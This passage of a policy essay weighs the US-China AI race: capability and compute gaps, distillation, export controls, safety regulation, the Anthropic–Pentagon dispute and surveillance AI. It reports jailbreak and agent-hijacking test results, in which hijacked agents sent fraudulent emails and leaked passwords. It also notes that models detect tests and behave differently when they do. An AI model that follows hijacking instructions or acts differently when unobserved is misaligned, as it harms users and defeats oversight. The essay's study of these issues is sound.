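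Some reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. A 3% difference in scores might represent a few weeks of progress on a test where models are improving quickly, or a year on one where nearly every model is close to full marks.

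All these methods compare publicly available models. A commenter in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* noted that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 two months after its release. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model internally when it released Opus 4.6, and the commenter thought this alone made the true gap about six months. A company that uses its best models for its own research may be further ahead than its products suggest.

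### The compute gap

The United States has a much larger advantage in compute. Estimates range from twofold to more than thirtyfold, largely because they compare different things.

| What the estimate compares | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Power of the best Nvidia and Huawei chips (Feith) | 5 to 8 times, possibly 17 times by 2027 |
| Total compute that Nvidia and Huawei produce in a year (an analysis cited by Anthropic) | 25 times in 2026, 50 times in 2027 |
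| Compute available to each country if America tightens its controls (a study cited by Anthropic) | About 11 times |
| Compute each country adds in 2026, without smuggling (Institute for Progress, cited by Astral Codex Ten) | 31 times |
| The same, if smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 times |
| The same, if America allows sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 times |

Anthropic says Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It also leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies own, smuggle or rent, so it shows how far China is from replacing those chips but exaggerates the difference in what the two countries' developers can use.

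In a November 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander estimated that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years. Most measured gaps between American and Chinese models are four to eight months. If Alexander's estimate is about right, Chinese developers are making up at least a third of the expected gap in other ways. Skilled researchers and more efficient methods may explain some of the difference, though Alexander doubts that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have kept up by evading the chip controls and copying American models.

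### How an advance reaches China

Advances spread most simply through published research. When a company describes a new training method, every competitor can use it. Even if the company keeps the details secret, competitors learn that the method is worth looking for. Alexander thinks most advances in either country quickly spread to the other or are stolen.

Distillation copies a model by training another model on its answers. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories do this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect such answers and of hiding their access behind other companies' services. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique. In ChinAI,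 Jeffrey Ding questions whether Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books, is the right company to complain. Neither objection addresses how much distillation helps China.

Distillation's contribution is hard to measure. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" and probably does better on tests than in practical work. The Decoder suggested that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at hacking. This would make sense if American companies block most answers about hacking, because a copy can learn only from the answers it receives.

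Chinese developers can benefit from American models without copying them, for example by using them to write code and run experiments. A better American model can therefore speed up Chinese research directly. An open-weight release helps even more, because it gives every rival the model itself.

Knowledge also spreads when experienced staff change employers. An engineer who moves to a rival laboratory knows which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish that. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an 89% fall in the number of specialists moving to the United States, so more of what Chinese researchers know is likely to stay in China.

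Theft could be the quickest way to catch up. A spy who copied a model's trained parameters would immediately erase that model's lead, whether it was one month or one year. The spy's country would still need enough chips to run the model widely and to train its successor.

### When speed pulls the rival along

If China advances mainly by following, faster American progress does little to lengthen the lead. Suppose an American company releases a model three months earlier than planned. If a Chinese developer is building an equivalent independently, the early release doesn't help it, and the lead grows by three months. If the developer depends entirely on copying, it can also start three months earlier, and the lead stays the same. If the early release lets the developer move up its own release by two months, the lead grows by one month.

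To turn this into *dq*, suppose that each extra month of lead raises the chance that the democracy leads by two percentage points. With the other numbers from the earlier example, the break-even risk is about 2.7 percentage points if none of the gain reaches China, 0.9 if two thirds of it does, and zero if all of it does. Nobody has measured the share that reaches China, but it can matter as much as the size of the advance.

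The record since 2023 fits the copying argument, but it would also fit two countries advancing independently at the same speed. On Epoch AI's index, the American frontier rose from about 126 points with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 154 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Chinese models were still within a few months to a year of it. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to see whether Chinese progress slowed when American progress did, and American companies have not slowed down for long enough to find out.

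If China mostly copies American advances, America could slow down without losing much of its lead, because China would soon have less to copy. But if China mostly advances independently, a three-month American pause could shorten its lead by nearly three months. Kimi K3's strength in some kinds of coding suggests that Chinese laboratories can at least refine what they learn, so they would probably keep improving during a pause, though perhaps more slowly.

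The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays constant. If American progress doubles in speed and China remains seven months behind, those seven months contain twice as much progress. Mowshowitz argued that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that each month now mattered more. Faster progress could therefore strengthen the leader's military advantage without giving it more time for safety.

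### When a lead compounds

AI that speeds up AI research could make the gap in ability grow much faster. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. An American developer finishes its first four generations after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months. A Chinese developer that starts seven months later and works at the same pace stays seven months behind. The American developer is one generation ahead when it finishes its first generation and three ahead when it finishes its fourth.

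In this example, the feedback makes a seven-month lead far more valuable but does not lengthen it. The lead grows only if the American developer also improves faster than the Chinese one, which it might do with more compute. If a chip shortage doubled the time each Chinese generation took, China would finish its first generation 19 months after America and its fourth 29.5 months after. Anthropic expects this kind of effect from an advantage in compute.

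The compounding depends on keeping the improvements private. If China could copy every generation seven months after its release, and had enough compute to do so, its shortage of chips would not add to the delay. A company that kept its best model for internal research would be harder to follow, because outsiders could not distil a model they could not access. Using an advance this way could raise *dq* considerably, but the secrecy would also give outsiders less chance to notice that the model was dangerous.

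Published measurements don't yet show the American lead compounding. American companies already use AI heavily in their research, but most estimates of the lead in mid-2026 were no larger than the earlier average. The effect might be hidden in unreleased models, or it might appear later, so an advance that does little for the lead today could matter more when AI can do most of the research.

### Slowing the rival

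Export controls lengthen the American lead by slowing Chinese developers. A control that delayed them by two months would add two months to the lead, whereas a three-month American advance would add only one month if two thirds of it spread to China. Since the control would not require American developers to hurry, someone who wants a democracy to lead can support the control and oppose the advance.

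On Alexander's figures, the controls have a large effect on the lead. If the time advantage rises with the logarithm of the compute ratio, a tenfold compute advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, but a twofold advantage is worth only about four to seven. Selling advanced chips to China, by reducing the ratio from ten to two, could then shorten the American lead by roughly eight to 17 months, which is more than the entire current lead by most measurements.

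Chinese companies can still use American chips despite the export controls. Anthropic cites a prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of servers that the defendants allegedly diverted to China. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the export rules cover sales of chips but not remote access to them. Alexander notes that the agency responsible for stopping smuggling has about $50 million a year for work on chips. Better enforcement could lengthen the lead without new restrictions.

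Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* argues that the controls have not, at least at first sight, created a significant gap between the two countries' best models. The controls could still be working if the gap would have been even smaller without them. The shortage of compute has also affected Chinese companies' ability to serve customers. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions because of it, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

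### Whether controls push China towards its own chips

The main objection to American chip export controls, which Ding raises in ChinAI, is that they may push China to make its own advanced chips. The United States would then have gained a few years of advantage but lost its strongest means of influence.

Anthropic and Alexander reply that China would develop its own chips anyway. Beijing began its large programmes to support chip-making years before the controls, and Alexander thinks it would use imported chips while continuing to develop its own. Offering China American chips evidently does not stop it from developing its own, since it has refused Nvidia's H200 chips. In January 2026 Beijing told its agents to block imports of them, and in April the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had not sold any (quoted in Eye on China).

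The objection could still be partly right, since a government that was already pursuing self-sufficiency might pursue it harder under pressure. Chinese chipmakers lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and can't make enough high-speed memory. According to Alexander, China expects catching up to take about ten years, so the objection matters mainly if the decisive systems take longer than that to arrive.

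### What safety rules would cost the lead

In his November 2025 essay, Alexander estimates the effect of safety rules on the same scale. The rules he considers would require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. He starts with the annual budgets of two nonprofits that run such tests, METR (about $5 million) and Apollo Research (about $15 million), and assumes a large company would spend $25 million. He guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to the cost of training.

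People at AI companies told him that delay, staff and complexity would cost more than the tests, and suggested a figure of 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times, a loss of three to six days by the same conversion from compute to time.

Alexander also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and governments adopted many such rules. A rule that raised costs by 10% would shorten the lead by two to four weeks, and ten such rules could shorten it by five to ten months, enough to erase the present gap. So his estimate does not show that America could adopt any amount of regulation and keep its lead. The estimate also treats delay as proportional to cost, but a rule that stopped work on a model for two months could shorten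 the lead by up to two months, however cheap the tests were. A rule that only delayed the model's sale might shorten it much less, because the company could keep using the model in its research.

Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models, and protection against an AI that tries to escape also helps against spies. Technology that tracks the location of chips would make smuggling harder. If such rules prevented one serious theft, that could easily make up for a few days of delay.

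### Leading in capability and leading in use

A country can have the best models while its companies use a rival's, as Perplexity does in offering its subscribers Kimi K2.5. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and adoption, but were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. According to Anthropic, which sells closed models, businesses in May 2026 still used Chinese open-weight models less than the best closed ones.

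This fits the two countries' strategies. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes American laboratories as focused on frontier models that need enormous compute, while China has organised around open development and rapid deployment. A business that wants to sort customer messages may not need the world's best model. On CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model in five of seven cases. But Chinese models are not always cheaper. Artificial Analysis put the cheapest version of GPT-6 Astra at $0.82 per task and the cheapest version of Kimi K3 at $1.15.

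Whether this affects *q* depends on how AI gives a country power. If the decisive event is one laboratory building superintelligence, it hardly matters which models companies use for work such as customer service. If power comes from using good AI throughout the economy and the army, a seven-month lead at the frontier may matter less than cheap models that people use. Even then, American companies that adopt Chinese models also become more productive, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers does not depend on the developer to keep it working. NIST warns that security flaws and censorship in the models may still put users at risk.

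Another advance at the frontier would do little to win over customers who choose a model for its price or because they can run it themselves. Cheap American open-weight models might win them over, but Chinese developers could download those models too, so the more capable they were, the more they would help China catch up.

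## Whether governments or companies decide how safely AI is built

The chance of loss of control under a democratic lead (*mD*) might differ from the chance under an authoritarian lead (*mA*) because the two governments make developers behave differently. It might also differ because some companies happen to be more careful than others. In that case, which company leads would be better evidence of safety than which country it is from.

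Anthropic expects the political system in which the most advanced AI is built to shape the rules for developing it. A government can require product registration or licensing, pass safety laws, attach conditions to its own purchases, demand that companies protect against spies, or take control of a company. The timing also matters. A regulator who inspects a chatbot before its release can keep it from giving forbidden answers, but developers could lose control of an AI earlier, while training it or using it for research.

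### What Beijing controls

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains how to test the model. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

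Chinese models show the effects of censorship. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot seems to have done little beyond what the regulator cared about.

Beijing could use the same registration system to enforce tests for deception or hacking ability, but it has mostly left those dangers to guidance and voluntary frameworks. The official *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) lists loss of control as a risk but does not require companies to run particular tests for it. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed voluntary framework the same year, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It defines "red lines" that an AI must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The 2023 measures also exempt models developed but not offered to the public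 in China, so they do little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

The Party has other ways to influence companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. If Victor Shih is right that DeepSeek already has people whose job is to stop its AI if necessary, the Party could intervene during training without passing a new law. Beijing also showed that it would overrule companies that wanted more compute when it told its agencies to block Nvidia's H200 chips. But Z.ai and Moonshot released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 apparently without close official scrutiny, so Chinese developers still seem to make most decisions about dangerous abilities themselves.

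### What Washington and the states control

The US government has less power over what a company releases. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In June 2026 Amodei was still asking for a federal power to block dangerous models.

Federal testing relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. For its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Companies are giving the government fairly deep access, but they could withdraw it, and CAISI has no authority to prevent a release.

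California has gone further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies most strictly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade human oversight. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

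California's law covers more of what AI companies do internally than Chinese registration does, but the state cannot block a release. It can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published plan or concealing an incident, which is tiny compared with a training run that costs billions. The law probably works more through publicity and whistleblower protections than through fines. It may not last, because in December 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

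In both the United States and China, companies mostly decide how carefully to train and test their models. Beijing could intervene more easily than Washington, but so far it has concentrated on the content models produce.

### The cross-country safety tests

In September 2025 NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, published the most widely quoted comparison of American and Chinese safeguards. Its testers sent several models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

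The testers also built agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the study covered three DeepSeek models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Because the figures compare one Chinese company with two American ones, they are weak evidence about either country as a whole. American models have not always done well either; GPT-4o did poorly in Cisco's tests.

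Newer results show that DeepSeek's weakness has persisted. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (*Security Stress Test*, 2026) attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

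Other Chinese companies have done better. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that a three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 malicious hacking requests, using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the model refused most of them. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building attacks on real software flaws. It seems to be better at recognising malicious wording than dangerous work. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

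Part of the difference comes from how companies release their models. CAISI tested the American models in July with all their developers' filters in place. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the test excluded any extra filters on Z.ai's service. This is a fair way to measure the danger of an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. But the result reflects the decision to publish the model as well as the quality of its safety training. An American company that published its best model would create the same problem.

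### What the tests miss

Resisting misuse is different from being aligned. An AI that did whatever its user asked would fail every jailbreak test, but its developers might find it easy to correct or switch off. Another AI could refuse every request for a weapon while pursuing a goal of its own. The 94% and 8% figures therefore matter a great deal for terrorism and crime, but much less for estimating *mA* and *mD*, the chances of loss of control.

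The hijacking tests come closer to measuring alignment, because they check whether an agent keeps working for its user when someone else tries to redirect it. But they only cover failures caused by an outsider. A test of alignment would have to show what the AI does when nobody is attacking it and it believes nobody is watching. That is difficult because models increasingly recognise tests. The Next Web describes research by Neo Research on Chinese models that behave differently when they detect a test, and developers have also found American models that can recognise tests.

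Companies' publications could help fill the gap. Anthropic says that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Laboratories may run tests without publishing them, so the count measures how open they are more directly than how careful they are. But openness has some value of its own, because outsiders can find mistakes in published tests.

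### Differences between companies

One index grades companies in both countries by the same standards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is Max Tegmark, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on their handling of current harms, their plans for controlling far more capable systems, and other aspects of safety. These were the overall grades in the *AI Safety Index* for winter 2025:

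| Grade | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| C+ | Anthropic, OpenAI | None |
| C | Google DeepMind | None |
| D | xAI, Meta | Z.ai, DeepSeek |
| D− | None | Alibaba |

On the usual scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1, the American companies average about 1.7 and the Chinese companies about 0.9. The gap between the countries is therefore about 0.8 points, while the best and worst American companies are 1.3 points apart. Knowing that a company is American raises the grade we should expect, but xAI and Meta did no better than Z.ai and DeepSeek. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.)

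The index depends heavily on published information, which favours companies that write a lot about safety. It also grades effort and planning, and nobody knows how much the risk differs between a company graded C+ and one graded D. The Chinese companies' grades are close together, but there are only three of these companies, so that may be chance.

If companies differ this much, *mD* depends on which American company leads. Suppose two companies are equally likely to lead, and the chance of loss of control is 15% with one and 35% with the other. *mD* is then 25%. If an advance by the careless company makes it three times as likely to lead as the other, *mD* rises to 30%. If the careful company makes the same advance instead, *mD* falls to 20%. With *mA* at 25%, an American lead would be more dangerous than a Chinese one after the careless company's advance and safer after the careful company's,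 though both advances might lengthen the American lead by the same number of months.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies' freedom to decide how safely they build AI depends on what happens when a government objects to their choices. In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic change its rules for Claude, and the company refused.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon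 signed a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who had the authority to decide how Claude could be used.

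On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defence), met Amodei and praised Claude's abilities. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the second implied that the military needed a product the first treated as too dangerous to use.

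Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amodei noted in an internal memo that within hours OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and he dismissed the safety measures in that deal as theatre.

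Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo by a senior official, Emil Michael, who called Anthropic hostile and warned that it might disable Claude during a military operation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei to say the two sides were very close to agreeing on a contract.

Government lawyers later described a narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. They said the directives would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

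### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. A federal court in California suspended the government's measures that month. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation because it was reluctant to manage military procurement during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reviewed its decision and upheld it in June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

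The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law used by the Pentagon | Section 3252, on military systems | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Whether a supplier needs a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
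| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose inner workings nobody fully understands. In April the government had discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

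The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped it from performing tasks for government users. An earlier dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what the Pentagon asked. Lin treated both episodes as minor. She found that the refusals had involved a commercial version of Claude at a health agency, where Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

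Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no hidden switch for disabling Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon cannot use AI that is "trapped in amber". The Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them. The majority accepted that the company had good intentions but ruled them irrelevant under the 2018 law. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to obey the secretary or risk the same label.

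The two laws define the risk differently, so both rulings can stand, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November.

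### Who decided

Anthropic went on selling Claude with the two restrictions, but the Pentagon was free to buy AI from companies that asked for less. One careful company can therefore refuse to take part in something, but it can't prevent it unless its rivals also refuse or its product is much better than theirs. Hegseth's praise for Claude suggests that the model's quality gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but not enough to get the Pentagon to accept its terms.

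Supporters of the government can reply that this is how a democracy ought to work, because voters can remove a president but did not choose Amodei and cannot dismiss him. A supplier that could interrupt a military operation would hold a power no electorate had given it. That is a good argument for letting the Pentagon buy its AI elsewhere, a right Anthropic never disputed, but a much weaker one for trying to cut the company off from every other business that works with the military.

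It is also unclear that the alternative was a decision by voters. Congress had not voted on how the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" left the choice to the executive wherever the law was silent. Anthropic's contract was doing the work of a missing law, and doing it badly, because a contract protects the public only as long as the government keeps the same supplier. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever company it used. (Whether such laws would hold against a government with very powerful AI is a separate question.)

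In this dispute the government pushed for fewer restrictions on AI. An elected government that wants military power may make companies less careful, although many arguments for a democratic lead assume the opposite. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could strengthen that pressure. The majority treated the restrictions Anthropic builds into its model as part of the risk, and Anthropic builds them in partly through the training that makes Claude refuse to help build biological weapons. A company that wants military contracts might respond by training a model to obey every order. That model could be more useful to a commander, but it could also be more dangerous if the commander were reckless, and it would not necessarily be easier to align.

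Companies may also become more reluctant to speak publicly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* made a similar point about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If the next company with doubts keeps quiet, the public will lose one of its few ways to learn what the government wants to do with AI.

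Still, Anthropic was able to refuse, explain its reasons publicly, sue, and win one of its two cases. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to defy the Party in this way. The difference matters most when the government wants something reckless. A government that can intervene quickly might be safer when a company is reckless, if its officials understand the danger.

### If governments take over

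Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It could do this without buying a company, by becoming the main customer and dictating terms, using the Defense Production Act to direct the companies' work, or bringing their best researchers and chips together in a single project. Hegseth chose the designation instead of the act, so the courts in Anthropic's case did not have to decide whether the act could force a company to supply an AI without its restrictions.

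A single national project could protect AI models better than companies do, by guarding them the way states guard nuclear secrets. This would make it harder for China to steal them. The project would also end the race among American companies, so its managers could use the country's lead over China to take more time for safety work, provided that China did not speed up.

Political leaders who took over AI development to beat China could be less willing to delay it than a company's managers. The United States would also lose the variety that now exists among its laboratories. In the earlier example, with one company at 15% and another at 35%, a government project might adopt the careful company's methods or the careless one's, so *mD* could be either figure. If the project made a serious mistake, there might be no other American laboratory close enough to the frontier to notice it.

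The government would also be inspecting its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. After critics had complained for years about the conflict of interest, Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. CAISI would face a similar conflict if it had to judge a project that the president wanted finished quickly. Secrecy rules would make it harder for employees to warn anyone outside, and no company would be able to refuse.

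China's government could take over its laboratories with less legal resistance. It too could then concentrate chips, which are scarcer there, but it would lose the competition among private companies that has kept China within months of the frontier. If both governments took over, differences among companies would matter much less, and *mD* and *mA* would depend mainly on how each country's leaders handled bad news from their engineers.

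A government could also take over only part of the work. It could guard the companies' models and chips against theft and require outside tests before large training runs, while leaving several companies to develop AI separately. This would be somewhat slower and less unified than a single project, but a careful company could still refuse an order, and its researchers could still check other companies' work.

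## Whether a democracy's limits on power would survive very powerful AI

The case for a democratic lead assumes that the leading country will still be a democracy after gaining far more power than any government has had. If it might not be, *vD*, the value of a controlled future under a democratic lead, has to include futures in which an American leader uses AI to rule without consent. People who fear a Chinese lead often expect AI to make one-party rule permanent. The same technology could free an American president, or the head of an AI company, from current limits on their power.

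### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps autocrats comes from facial recognition, a tool much weaker than superintelligence. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied the Chinese government's use of it. The study combined 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with government contracts. Of almost three million contracts, about 28,000 were purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies.

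Local security agencies bought more of this AI in the three months after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, later purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies).

It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced protest. Troubled places buy more AI, so a simple comparison might make AI look like a cause of unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. They found that weather that usually brings unrest had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced this effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't either,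 which makes it less likely that the places with more AI were simply better governed.

The margin of error on the figure of a quarter runs from almost no effect to about half. Fewer protests also don't prove that a regime is safer, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI yet. But they found signs that repression and AI can strengthen each other. In the two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks.

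The study's main analysis is a poor guide to Xinjiang because it leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the region's security contracts. Other evidence shows how the authorities used surveillance there. In 2019 Human Rights Watch took apart an app used by the Xinjiang police and found that the authorities considered it suspicious to avoid the front door or use too much electricity, among other behaviour. The same year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked government bulletin covering one week in June 2017. The system behind the app had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps. Software helped to choose the names, but the authorities still needed many people to do the questioning and detaining.

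### Exports, and whether technology changes a regime

A Chinese lead could also strengthen dictators elsewhere. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by China and 215 by the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of unrest. Their purchases of other advanced Chinese technology, such as robots, did not rise in those years. American sales of surveillance AI were not similarly skewed towards autocracies, though American companies may be less willing to announce such deals.

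Mature democracies bought surveillance AI too, averaging about 18 purchases each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. This is partly because they buy more of every kind of advanced technology. The economists found no later decline in election quality in mature democracies that bought surveillance AI from China.

That result supports a common objection to fears about AI, that technology seldom changes a country's type of regime by itself. Governments that already faced few limits used surveillance to tighten their control, while governments that faced strong limits bought similar products and kept holding fair elections. In an article on interest.co.nz, the economists say they think a regime that wants more control buys surveillance AI and weakens its institutions at the same time, and they do not claim that the imported AI causes the institutions to decay. Technology can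 also help a government's opponents, as social media has helped protest movements in many countries.

Even if a tool cannot create a dictatorship, it might help one last. The same article reports suggestive evidence that autocracies and weak democracies that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely than similar countries to become mature democracies. This is a reason to lower *vA*, the value of a controlled future under an authoritarian lead, because a Chinese lead might make it harder for people in many countries to remove their rulers.

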